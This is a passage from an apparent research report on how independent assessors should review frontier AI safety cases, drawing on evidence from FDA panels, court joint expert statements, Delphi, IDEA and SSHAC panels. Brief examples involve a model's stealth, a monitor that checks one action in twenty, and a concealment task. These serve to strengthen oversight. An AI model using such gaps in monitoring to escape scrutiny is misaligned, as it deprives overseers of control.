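Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 expert panel votes on 813 questions. They found that 48% of votes were unanimous when members voted one after another, against 29% when they voted simultaneously. Using a statistical model of how members form their opinions, they estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of sequential votes went against what the member would otherwise have chosen. Temporary members were more easily swayed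 than regular ones. This is some reason for concern about safety reviews, where many assessors are new to the work.

Under the old procedure, unlike in the cascade model, later voters had heard reasons as well as votes, and had usually discussed the product beforehand. They apparently still herded, possibly because people follow others to avoid standing out, and not only because they think the others know more. Saab's *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* finds that FDA experts' desire to conform can override their own judgment. Fuller written reasons would do little to reduce that desire.

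*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA meetings between 1999 and 2016, offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. Members who expect to see others' votes before casting their own have less reason to ask questions during the discussion. After the change, members directed more of their questions to one another, shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. The study attributes over half of the fall in unanimity to these broader discussions and finds no statistically significant effect of the voting method beyond that. Its measure of breadth is fairly crude, since it depends on how widely the words in a transcript vary in meaning. Under either explanation, hiding the votes seems to have helped members contribute what they knew.

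Less agreement is not an improvement in itself, because a committee that voted at random would rarely be unanimous either. The same study therefore looked at what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved:

| Later problem | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Given a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, after approval without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

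The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not become stricter overall. These results are encouraging but not conclusive. All the committees switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around that time. The newer drugs had also had less time to be withdrawn or given boxed warnings. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall in boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not.

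*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an older study, examined split votes on one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, though simple herding would have led them to join the majority. The study left out unanimous votes, so it could not detect herding that led every member to vote the same way. But the pattern in split votes also held when members voted simultaneously, so hiding the votes may not remove every effect of speaking order.

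The FDA's experience supports hiding assessors' verdicts on a safety case until all of them have given one. It is weaker evidence for having assessors reach a verdict before any discussion, because FDA committee members discussed the product before voting under both procedures. Agreement matters to those who receive the advice. The FDA followed 97.4% of its committees' unanimous recommendations, compared with 81.8% of majority ones.

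### What parallel review misses

Parallel review avoids cascades because no assessor sees another's verdict, but it also means that no assessor tests another's reasoning. Suppose four assessors accept a case and a fifth rejects it after noticing that the test software cut off the model's answers halfway through. A majority vote would approve the case. That would be reasonable in the 70% model, where every judgment deserves equal weight. But in a real review, a fault that one person can demonstrate should count for more than four people's failure to notice it. The other four would probably change their minds if someone showed them the fault.

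Dividing the case into parts creates another problem, because some faults only appear when someone reads two parts together. Suppose one assessor reviews a model's stealth and another reviews the system that monitors it. The first accepts that the model is not stealthy enough to cause harm, assuming that the monitor checks every action. The second accepts a monitor that checks only one action in twenty, assuming that the model is not stealthy. Each conclusion is reasonable if its own assumption holds, so neither assessor has made a mistake within their remit, but together the conclusions are circular.

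Barrett and colleagues include faults of this sort in a checklist for authors. Authors use it to check whether any claim relies on the conclusion it is meant to support, whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, and whether separate safety cases make compatible assumptions. Someone has to read beyond a single assessor's remit to answer these questions. Under the published terms of OpenAI's embedded pilot, none of the four assessors has this job.

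### Separate judgment first, discussion second

Joint review tries to add the scrutiny that parallel review lacks while keeping its independence. To do this, the assessors need to read the same version of the case and record their verdicts and reasons before they compare notes. When they do compare notes, they can examine the defeaters that others found and are more likely to notice conflicting assumptions. Discussion can also spread a mistake or put pressure on a dissenter, so the first verdicts need to stay on record. The decision-maker can then see whether any assessors changed their minds and ask what persuaded them.

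This is compatible with most of the scheme that Barrett and colleagues propose. The authors and internal challengers can still work in sequence and repair the case as they go. Only the third-party stage needs to change. The developer would freeze the case while the third-party assessors form their first judgments, and only then give them the record of earlier defeaters, so that they could still use what the internal challengers learned.

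The main drawback of joint review is the expert time it takes. METR took two weeks to produce its draft review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Five assessors who each needed that long would take ten weeks in sequence, even with no revisions to the safety case in between. If they worked at the same time, they would finish their first judgments in two weeks and might need another week or two for discussion. Joint review could therefore be faster than sequential review, which matters when a safety case may cover only a few months of new models. But it would still take ten assessor-weeks before the discussion began, whereas five specialists who divided the case cleanly might need only two in total. A developer could reduce the time required by reserving joint review for the branches on which the top-level claim most depends, although someone would first have to identify those branches correctly.

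## How do courts get opposing experts to list their disagreements?

Courts often have to choose between two experts who studied the same facts and reached opposite conclusions. Traditionally, each expert testified separately and the other side's lawyer cross-examined them. In concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", the experts testify together and can answer each other directly. They usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. The disagreements become the agenda for the hearing. This procedure is the closest established precedent for a shared list of disagreements between safety case assessors.

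Concurrent evidence developed in Australia. Oxera's *Using the 'hot tub'* mentions a 1985 insurance case as one of the first times a court there used it, and the Federal Court of Australia introduced a formal rule for it in 1998. England already had expert meetings and joint statements when it formally added concurrent evidence in 2013.

### From separate reports to a joint statement

The English procedure comes from rule 35.12 in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* and from a practice direction, also published by the Ministry of Justice, that fills in the details:

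1. Each expert writes a report for the court. If opinion on a question varies, the report must summarise the range and give reasons for the expert's own view.
2. The two sides exchange reports and consider whether the experts' meeting needs an agenda. If it does, they try to agree on one, which must not be hostile in tone or contain leading questions. The court can also specify issues that the experts must discuss.
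3. The experts talk, normally without lawyers. Lawyers may attend only if the court orders it or if all the parties and experts agree, and even then they should not normally intervene.
4. The experts sign a joint statement within seven days of finishing. The parties must receive it within 14 days of signing.

The statement lists where the experts agree, where they disagree and briefly why, and anything that could be done to resolve the disagreements. It also lists any important issues that nobody had raised before and how far the experts agree on them.

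For example, suppose two experts estimate a car's speed from a 30-metre skid mark on a road with a 40 mph limit. If the car skidded to a stop, its initial speed was √(2μgd), where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the length of the skid. One expert assumes a dry road (μ = 0.7) and gets 45 mph. The other assumes a wet road (μ = 0.45) and gets 36 mph. The experts disagree about whether the driver was speeding, but their joint statement would show that they agree on the formula and the length of the skid and differ only about friction. They could also propose in the statement to settle the matter by looking up the weather that day.

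Expert witnesses in English courts have a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to whoever pays them, and they do not need a party's permission to sign the joint statement. According to St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts' Joint Statement* (2019), nobody may instruct an expert to refuse or delay agreement, and an expert may not accept such an instruction. An agreement between experts does not bind the parties unless they expressly accept it. No one can refer at trial to what the experts said in their discussion unless the parties agree, so an expert can try out a concession without a lawyer quoting it later. An expert who significantly changes an opinion must explain the change in the joint statement.

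Australia's Federal Court has similar rules, with a few additions that would suit a safety review. Under its *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016), the court can appoint a facilitator for the experts' conference. The court, the parties or the experts can help prepare a list of issues in neutral language, and the joint report has a category for partial agreement. In some cases a court official drafts the report and asks the experts to confirm that it accurately reflects their opinions. When the experts write it themselves, lawyers might try to influence the wording. *Draft Instructions for Expert Conferences*, on the court's website, addresses this by having the experts draft their answers topic by topic and withhold every draft from the lawyers, even after the meeting.

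In both countries, experts may meet before they write their reports. The Australian note allows a conference before the experts have reached a final opinion. *Preliminary (pre-report) experts' meetings* (Rix, 2024) explains that judges in England's Technology and Construction Court usually direct experts to meet before they exchange reports, so that they can speak freely without worrying that they are departing from something they have already put in writing. Joint review gives up some of this freedom by recording verdicts first. But an early meeting brings back anchoring, and if the experts converge, nobody can tell what each would have concluded alone. A compromise is to record the first verdicts but treat a change of mind as normal, and have assessors explain it in writing, as English experts must.

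### Questioning the experts together

If the experts still disagree by the time of the trial, an English judge can order concurrent evidence. The judge sets an agenda, or approves one the parties have agreed, based on the disagreements in the joint statement. The experts take the oath, and the judge goes through the agenda issue by issue, asking each expert in turn for their views. The judge may also let the experts question each other. The lawyers then ask questions to test or clarify an answer, or to raise something the judge has left out. Finally, the judge may summarise the experts' positions and ask them to confirm or correct the summary.

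The Australian guidelines similarly suggest that each expert might begin by explaining the main disagreements in their own words, and tell the judge not to let one expert "overwhelm or overshadow" another.

The experts may still disagree at the end of this process. According to the Federal Court's note, there is nothing inherently wrong with experts reaching different conclusions. The judge decides any point still in dispute if the case depends on it.

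### Do these procedures work?

Hazel Genn, a professor at University College London, evaluated an English pilot of concurrent evidence that began in 2010. Judges in Manchester offered the procedure to parties in suitable cases and avoided those where an expert's credibility or independence was in doubt. By the end of 2011, only three cases using it had reached trial. They concerned whether vehicles were fit for purpose, damage to cargo, and a boundary dispute over about ten centimetres. *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot* (Genn, 2012) analysed 16 questionnaires from judges, lawyers and experts in these cases.

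Most respondents liked the procedure, including some on the losing side. They found it efficient, and it made the experts' evidence easier to compare. One engineer, who had been giving evidence for 43 years, was glad to explain his disagreements directly to the judge instead of relying on a lawyer to understand them first. Nobody thought it made experts less objective, but opinions differed on whether it made them more objective. Barristers, who do the cross-examining, tended to find it less rigorous than the traditional method, while two of the three judges found it more rigorous. Barristers may miss that role, but they may also notice untested claims that a judge overlooks.

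Genn called her evidence "admittedly slim" but still recommended adding concurrent evidence to the English rules as an option. An article in the New Law Journal described this as curious. The recommendation is easier to defend because the procedure would be optional, although three trials could not have shown much either way.

A larger evaluation followed in the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016). The council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, surveyed about 50 judges and invited lawyers and expert witnesses to respond through professional bodies, blogs and similar channels. It heard from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts. Only six judges answered the questions about results. The table shows how many respondents thought that concurrent evidence did better than other methods:

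| Aim | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving hearing time | 6 of 6 | 18 of 32 (56%) | 37 of 51 (73%) |
| Saving the parties money | 2 of 6 | 9 of 32 (28%) | 23 of 51 (45%) |
| Improving the quality of evidence | 5 of 6 | 27 of 32 (84%) | 30 of 51 (59%) |
| Helping the court to decide disputed points | 6 of 6 | 30 of 32 (94%) | 36 of 51 (71%) |

The experts were the least enthusiastic about the quality of the evidence, although they were probably best placed to notice technical mistakes. 44% of them said the procedure made experts more neutral, and 42% said it did not.

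The survey has weaknesses besides its size. Most of the lawyers had used concurrent evidence in arbitration, where the arbitrator may be an expert in the subject, and only four had used it in English courts. Some respondents had seen full cross-examination as well, so they were not all judging the same procedure. People who liked concurrent evidence may also have been more likely to reply.

The evidence on time is more concrete, though most of it is judges' estimates. In a dispute between the mapping company Streetmap and Google, the judge heard the economists in one day and thought the usual method would have taken two. Another judge finished in three days instead of an estimated five. But judges need more time to prepare, and the council concluded that this may sometimes outweigh the time saved in court.

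Genn summarises reports that concurrent evidence in Australia narrowed disputes, reduced partisanship and saved hearing time. She also quotes the Australian Law Reform Commission, which reported in 2000 that federal judges found the procedure very valuable and experts approved of it. Her summary gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how widely judges and experts shared these views.

These evaluations mainly measure satisfaction and time, and none tested whether courts reached the right answer more often. That would be difficult to test in real cases, because a court rarely learns the truth independently of the trial, but researchers could give mock judges a technical dispute with a known answer and compare the two procedures. Without such evidence, a safety reviewer can reasonably expect a joint statement to make disagreements easier to understand, but not necessarily to make verdicts more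 accurate.

### Confident speakers and untested agreement

Experts' main complaint was that confident people have an advantage. One told the Civil Justice Council that it was almost a case of "he who dominates wins". Another, who knew the opposing expert, noticed himself becoming more vocal and the other expert less so. A lawyer described an expert who deferred to a more senior colleague.

Alex Gunning, a barrister with experience of concurrent evidence in arbitrations, thought the problem was exaggerated. He argued that parties choose experts who can withstand cross-examination, and that an expert who would do badly in a joint session would probably do badly there too. This argument is weaker for safety reviews, which may need someone who understands a training method well but argues poorly. Judges can also limit the problem by changing who answers first, although 61% of the experts surveyed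 said this had not happened in their case.

Experts may also agree too readily. The Australian code directs them to try to reach agreement, and one lawyer in the English survey said that joint sessions tend to end in a middle ground rather than with one expert prevailing. In the skid example, the midpoint would be 41 mph, which is wrong for both a wet road and a dry one. But the code also requires experts who cannot agree to try to clarify the basis of their disagreement, and joint sessions don't always end in compromise. In the Streetmap case, the economists agreed on much of the basic economics but remained far apart on how to interpret some of the data.

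Lawyers can also push experts to keep disputes open. St John's Chambers describes a joint statement that did nothing to narrow the issues, and says the experts who wrote it seemed to have forgotten its purpose. Keeping lawyers out of the experts' meeting makes interference harder, but each expert still knows which side is paying them.

A more serious problem for safety review is that an agenda made of disagreements leaves out any mistake the experts share. Suppose both experts took the length of the skid from the same police sketch, but the true length was 40 metres. The driver would then have been doing 42 mph even on a wet road, and so was speeding under either expert's assumptions. But the length would not be on the agenda, because the experts agreed on it.

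English procedure helps keep issues from being overlooked, because the experts must list new ones and the lawyers can ask about anything the judge missed. But one lawyer in the survey described a judge who refused cross-examination on points that the experts' joint report seemed to settle. The council proposed inviting lawyers' questions after each topic, partly because questioning can reveal that experts who seemed to agree do not. In court, at least one side usually benefits from exposing a mistake the experts share. When assessors all rely on the same developer's data, there may be nobody with that incentive, so someone would need to check the agreed points too.

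### What carries over to a safety review

The joint statement itself would carry over easily to safety case reviews. A board of directors, like a judge, often has to decide between specialists without sharing their expertise, and would benefit from seeing why the assessors disagree and what might resolve it. The developer could stay out of the assessors' meeting, as lawyers stay out of experts' meetings, but be available to answer questions. A facilitator could draft the list of disagreements and have each assessor confirm it, as court officials sometimes do in Australia.

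Oxera describes experts who disagreed because the parties who hired them had told them to assume different facts. Nobody had asked whether they would reach the same conclusion if they accepted each other's assumptions, so they argued about the assumptions, even though they had no first-hand knowledge of the facts. Two assessors with different thresholds for severe harm could waste time in the same way. Asking each to judge the case by the other's threshold would show whether they disagree about anything else.

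Larger panels may need more time. A Scottish case about a collapsed tunnel had up to seven experts in a session, and one lawyer in the survey said a session with seven worked less well than one with two. However, an expert who took part in an eight-person session in New South Wales said everyone had ample opportunity to speak.

One judge in the survey thought concurrent evidence should be the default for disputes about valuation but would be "very dangerous" for cutting-edge scientific, engineering or medical issues. Frontier AI is much closer to those issues than to valuation. The danger is presumably greatest when the person asking the questions doesn't know enough to notice what the experts have missed, so a facilitator for a safety review would need more technical knowledge than most judges have.

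Courts also have powers that outside assessors lack. An English court can order a party to write down and hand over information that the other side cannot reasonably obtain. Anyone who verifies a false statement in an expert report without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. Assessors who work by agreement with a developer see only what the agreement allows. In OpenAI's embedded pilot, for example, the company chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If a dispute depends on evidence that the developer withholds, the assessors can record that it was withheld but cannot order the developer to produce it.

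A judge can also settle a dispute against the wishes of either party. The developer usually decides whether to release its own model, so it can go ahead despite serious unresolved disagreements unless a regulator or a binding agreement prevents it.

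## How do expert panels combine judgments, and does discussion improve them?

Many institutions need a group of experts to produce one answer, such as how likely a strong earthquake is to shake a nuclear plant, whereas a court can leave the experts' disagreement to the judge. Three procedures for producing one answer are relevant to joint review. In Delphi, the experts exchange anonymous written answers and never meet. In IDEA, they make private estimates, discuss them, and then make private estimates again. SSHAC, which earthquake specialists developed for nuclear plants, involves longer discussions and gives the experts separate roles.

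### Delphi: anonymous rounds with feedback

RAND, an American research organisation, dates its invention of Delphi to the late 1940s. The aim was to let experts learn from one another without the social pressures of a meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version:

1. Each expert says which issues matter. A facilitator turns the answers into a questionnaire that asks for numerical estimates.
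2. The experts fill in the questionnaire alone.
3. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers).
4. The experts revise their estimates. The facilitator may ask anyone outside the quartiles for reasons, which also stay anonymous.
5. The rounds continue until the answers settle down. The group's answer is the median or mean of the final estimates.

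In an invented example, five assessors estimate how often a stealthy model would fail a concealment task. They answer 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%. The facilitator reports a median of 30% and quartiles of 20% and 50%, then asks the assessors at 10% and 60% for their reasons. The one at 60% explains that the task also requires long-range planning, so even a stealthy model might fail it. Because the answers are anonymous, the others can raise their estimates without embarrassment, and they don't know whether the argument came from a professor or a new recruit.

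Rowe and Wright recommend that a Delphi panel have 5 to 20 experts with varied knowledge and run for about three rounds. They warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have good reasons to differ. They also recommend giving every expert equal weight, because it is usually hard to know in advance who is best, and people's ratings of their own expertise are unreliable. Two experiments with panels of between 3 and 11 people found no clear effect of panel size on accuracy, so a safety review would probably gain little from a very large panel.

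### IDEA: discussion between two private estimates

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a procedure named for its steps, "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert investigates the question and gives a first estimate alone. The experts then discuss the question and their reasoning, and each gives a second estimate. Finally, the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, for instance by averaging them.

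In conversation, the assessor who suspects that a task demands long-range planning could explain this in a minute and answer questions. In Delphi, each question might take another round. But conversation also lets articulate people dominate, so in IDEA the assessors return to individual estimates afterwards.

Most of IDEA's components are older. In the nominal group technique, from the early 1970s, participants also hold a discussion between private estimates. According to the guide, IDEA improves the accuracy of experts' judgments, and Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested it on questions about natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Three of the five people who ran that test also helped write the guide. Their results are useful, but a test by people with no stake in the protocol would be more convincing, especially one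 that used questions about AI.

### Why two earthquake studies disagreed

A seismic hazard analysis estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given amount in a given period. Engineers need this estimate to design a nuclear plant, but large earthquakes in the eastern United States are too rare for the estimate to come from data alone, so it depends heavily on expert judgment.

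In the 1980s, two large studies asked experts about earthquake hazard in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, ran the other. The two studies' average results differed significantly, and so did the assessments of individual experts within each study. The US Department of Energy's *Basis For Recommendations* (1992) mentions detailed investigations into why the two methods gave such different results.

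The NRC, the department and the institute then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which gave its name to the procedure it recommended. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) summarise its findings in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*. They concluded that differences between hazard studies were commonly procedural rather than technical. A National Academies panel that reviewed the committee's work noted that the specialists in the earlier studies were competent and had used the same or similar data.

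The committee found several faults in how earlier studies had used experts:

- Nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result.
- The experts had too little face-to-face discussion.
- They sometimes had to defend their own theories and judge everyone else's at the same time.
- Sponsors chose a rigid formula for combining the answers before they had seen them.
- The questions were vague or too narrow.
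- People dealt with unusual opinions by dismissing the expert instead of examining the argument.

Any of these faults could affect a safety case review. Suppose two teams of assessors examine the same case and evidence, and each team splits three to two in favour of accepting it. One team reports the majority verdict, while the other lets its leader, who is in the minority, decide. The teams would publish opposite verdicts even though their members were split in the same way.

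### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

SSHAC separates three roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A proponent argues for a particular theory or model. An evaluator considers a range of models and data, including ones developed by others. An integrator works out how to represent the range of informed opinion. One person can play different roles at different times, but everyone should know which one that person is playing.

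This would help with a common problem in AI safety, where the person who knows most about a testing method is often its inventor. The inventor could explain and defend the method to the other assessors as a proponent. If they also served as an evaluator, they would have to judge it by the same standards as competing methods.

Budnitz and colleagues describe a technique for these discussions called active listening, in which nobody can assume they have understood an argument until they can explain it back to the person who made it, whether or not they agree with it. This takes time, but it should catch disputes in which two assessors use the same word for different things.

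In the most elaborate studies, the committee put a technical facilitator/integrator in charge. Two or three people typically share this role, because one person rarely knows enough about earth science, hazard calculations and how to question experts. They run the discussions and take final responsibility for the combined result, so they have more power than the facilitator of a joint review, who would have no vote on the verdict.

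### What should the experts agree on?

The committee distinguished four types of consensus. Applied to the concealment task, they would be:

1. Every assessor gives the same number, say 30%.
2. Every assessor gives the same probability distribution, for example that the figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 60%.
3. The assessors hold different views but agree on a distribution that represents them as a group.
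4. They agree on a distribution that represents the wider community of experts.

SSHAC aims for the fourth type, which the committee thought might be the easiest to achieve. Experts who cannot settle a scientific question can often still agree on how opinion about it is divided.

The standard wording has since changed. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) says a study should capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, and the body and range describe the uncertainty around it, including less likely views that an expert could still defend. This standard suits safety review better than a survey of opinion would, because a view's place in the result depends on whether someone can defend it, not only on how many people hold it.

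The difference matters most when one expert disagrees with everyone else. An earlier hazard study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a five-person panel with equal weights, this opinion alone would raise the combined probability to at least 20%. The committee suggested asking the panel, including the outlier, how many other specialists would agree. If the answer was one in a hundred, the integrator could weight the opinion at 1%. If everyone else put the probability near zero, the combined probability would then fall from about 20% to about 1%.

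That is sensible if the aim is to represent a scientific community, but it would be dangerous to treat defeaters this way. In the earlier example, only one assessor noticed that the test software cut off the model's answers. The committee's definition of an outlier gives some protection, because it covers only experts whose views are far from everyone else's and who can't support them with data or reasoning that the others find solid. An assessor who can demonstrate the software fault would not meet this definition. However, a correct argument could still lose its weight if the other assessors don't understand it.

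The committee considered equal weights appropriate if the experts were equally well informed and either completely independent or roughly equally dependent on one another. It thought independence unrealistic for people with similar training, so it tried to make them equally dependent by giving them the same data and having them learn one another's models. This is a reasonable way to prepare for averaging their judgments, but it means that five matching judgments at the end of a SSHAC study are not five independent confirmations.

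### Four levels, with reviewers who watch throughout

A SSHAC study can be anything from a small literature review to a project with dozens of participants. The committee defined four levels, and the cost and complexity rise with each:

| Level | Who evaluates the evidence | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Mainly through published work |
| 2 | A small team | The team also questions outside experts |
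| 3 | A larger team | Experts present data and defend their models at workshops |
| 4 | A panel of experts, each making an individual evaluation | The panel debates at workshops, and the facilitator/integrator combines the evaluations |

The goal is the same at every level, but the NRC argues that more participants and more interaction make a study more likely to capture the full range of defensible views, so the choice of level depends largely on how much assurance the regulator needs. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, operators of American nuclear plants re-evaluated their earthquake hazard in Level 3 studies. A Level 3 study has separate workshops on the important issues and available data, on alternative models, and on feedback on the preliminary results.

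Every study also needs a participatory peer review panel, which follows the work from start to finish. The panel checks that the team considered the relevant data and models, evaluated them without bias, captured the range of defensible views and documented its reasons. The review is not complete until the panel writes a closure letter.

Reviewers who watch the process can object while there is still time to act. If the team forgets to invite the main critic of a model, the reviewers can say so before the workshop. A reviewer who sees only the final report might never learn that the critic was missing. But reviewers who have given advice for months may become reluctant to criticise work that follows it. In a joint review, one or two observers could do a smaller version of this job by checking that the facilitator runs the discussion fairly and doesn't leave awkward points off the disagreement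 list. They would be more independent if they took no part in the assessment.

The NRC treats each study as a snapshot of what people knew at the time. To decide whether an old study needs updating, a team first carries out a Level 1 study with the new information and compares the results. It may then keep the old study, revise part of it or replace it. AI developers could copy this by having a small team check which branches of the previous safety case still hold for a new model, and then ask for a joint review of only the branches that have changed.

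Engineers have used the SSHAC procedure in the United States, Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, so it is workable and regulators accept its results. It is much harder to say whether it makes hazard estimates more accurate. The committee tested part of its method at a workshop and found it very useful, but it was judging its own design. Hazard studies estimate shaking so rare that it may occur only once in 10,000 years on average, so nobody can wait to see who was right. Assessors who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have much the same problem.

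### Is Delphi better than an ordinary meeting?

Delphi is easier to test because experimenters can ask questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments and counted which method did better in each:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary discussion group | 5 | 1 | 2 |
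| The average of separate estimates | 12 | 2 | 2 |

One further experiment favoured Delphi on general-knowledge questions and ordinary groups on forecasts.

The comparison between Delphi and ordinary groups is based on very few studies. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would still do better in at least five of six decisive studies about 11% of the time (7/64). The comparison with separate estimates looks stronger, but only five of the twelve favourable studies found a significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those may have analysed the same data. The other seven gave weaker support, such as a difference that was not statistically significant or appeared only under some conditions.

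Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that Delphi groups were less accurate in the last round than in the first on seven of eight questions. In one of the comparisons that ended in a tie, all the panellists had been given the same information, so they had little to learn from one another.

Many of the experiments used students, and some asked for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter. People who don't know the answer may sensibly move towards the group average, but that average consists of other people's guesses. Jolson and Rossow (1971) compared panels of computing staff and naval personnel, and found that accuracy rose over the rounds on questions in the panel's own field and fell on other questions. This is moderately encouraging for safety review if the assessors know the subject.

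Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. In comparisons with the nominal group technique, two studies favoured the nominal group, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. Structure therefore seems to help, but it's unclear whether experts should talk or write.

### Agreement and accuracy

Delphi panellists generally move closer together over the rounds. That alone is not a reason to trust them more. For numerical estimates, the relationship between agreement and accuracy is exact:

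average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates.

The five assessors answered 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%. If the true figure is 40%, their average of 34% is six points too low, so its squared error is 36. The variance of their estimates is 344, and the average squared error of the individual estimates is 380.

If discussion leads all five assessors to say 34%, the variance disappears. The typical assessor is now much more accurate, but the group's average is as wrong as before. If all five instead defer to a confident colleague who says 20%, they also agree completely, but the squared error of the group's average rises from 36 to 400. Someone who sees only the final estimates cannot tell whether discussion improved the average, left it unchanged or made it worse.

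### Evidence from grant panels

Reviewing grant applications is more like safety review than guessing the size of Jupiter is, because scientists read a long argument, weigh its strengths and weaknesses, and give it a score. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), two or three reviewers usually score an application before the panel meets. The whole panel then discusses it and gives final scores.

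Reviewers who work alone often disagree. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities of about 0.2 for a single reviewer in several fields, although one study found 0.80. A reliability of 1 would mean that reviewers ranked applications identically, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and also found low agreement.

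Averaging helps. If one reviewer has reliability r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.2, a panel of five reviewers has a reliability of about 0.56, and a panel of twenty has about 0.83. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. High reliability means only that another panel of the same kind would give similar scores, and both panels could share a mistaken view of what makes a good application.

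Discussion doesn't seem to have the same effect as adding reviewers. Pier and colleagues (2017) had mock NIH panels assess the same applications, and found that discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. Each panel seems to have settled on a view that depended partly on who its members were. If discussion had mostly helped reviewers to recognise an application's merits, the panels should have converged as well. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* also cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

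Discussion may also change fewer decisions than one would expect. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the line between funding and rejection. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* reports that in another review process, only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best final scores had been in the top 25 after the first phase. But patients and other stakeholders joined the scientists for the second phase, so the change may be due more to the new reviewers than to the discussion.

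These figures don't show whether the panels chose the best research, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants found that projects with worse scores later had fewer citations and patents. A reanalysis found that the scores had predictive value only among the top 2% of applications. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, the typical funding cutoff, they were barely better than chance. Citations are a poor measure of research quality, so these results are only a rough test of the panels' accuracy.

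Reviewers can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with merit. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found slightly less disagreement between reviewers of the same gender. A funder could therefore get slightly more agreement by appointing only men, but that would be no reason to expect better decisions. A varied group of assessors is likely to disagree more about a safety case, but may also find more of its faults.

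### When nobody has the whole picture

Discussion is most valuable when each person knows something the others don't, but groups are often bad at using this kind of information. Psychologists study the problem with hidden profile experiments, in which the evidence as a whole favours one option but the part everyone shares favours another.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is better. But each judge knows all three of A's weaknesses and only two of A's strengths. Each also knows all three of B's strengths and only two of B's weaknesses. B therefore looks better to every judge, and a vote would choose B unanimously. The judges can discover their mistake only by sharing what they know.

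Groups rarely pool their members' information well enough to reach the best decision. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) did a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, which test how groups decide when each member has information the others lack. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided than when every member had all of it. If fully informed groups succeeded 80% of the time, groups with divided information would succeed 10% of the time.

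In group discussions, people tend to mention and repeat what everyone already knows. Larger groups talk for longer and cover more of this shared information, but they do not necessarily bring out more of what only one member knows. Giving people a common goal doesn't solve the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which groups chose the worse option most of the time, even though the participants had the same preferences and money at stake.

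These experiments are deliberately difficult, because the researchers arrange the shared information to mislead the group. Assessors of a safety case would share more information from the start, since they would all read the same document. But that document comes from a developer who wants to show that the model is safe, and the evidence against it may be scattered among the assessors. One might know that a similar test failed at another company, while a second has seen confidential training data and a third has noticed a bug. Each might consider their own finding minor and accept the case, even though the three findings together would be enough to reject it.

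A list of disagreements might omit this, because all three assessors gave the same verdict. The facilitator therefore needs to collect each assessor's evidence and doubts as well as their verdict, and put facts that only one assessor knows on the agenda even when everyone agrees on the verdict.

Recording a verdict early could also make the problem worse. Experiments suggest that people who have formed a preference tend to judge new information in its favour, and that many groups would still choose wrongly even after sharing everything they know. A facilitator could reduce this risk by asking assessors for a provisional probability instead of a firm yes or no, and by telling them from the start that they will judge the case again.

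### Which parts of these procedures help?

There is fairly good evidence for having assessors make separate estimates first. The average of separate estimates is generally more accurate than individual ones, and in most Delphi experiments accuracy improved further once people received feedback.

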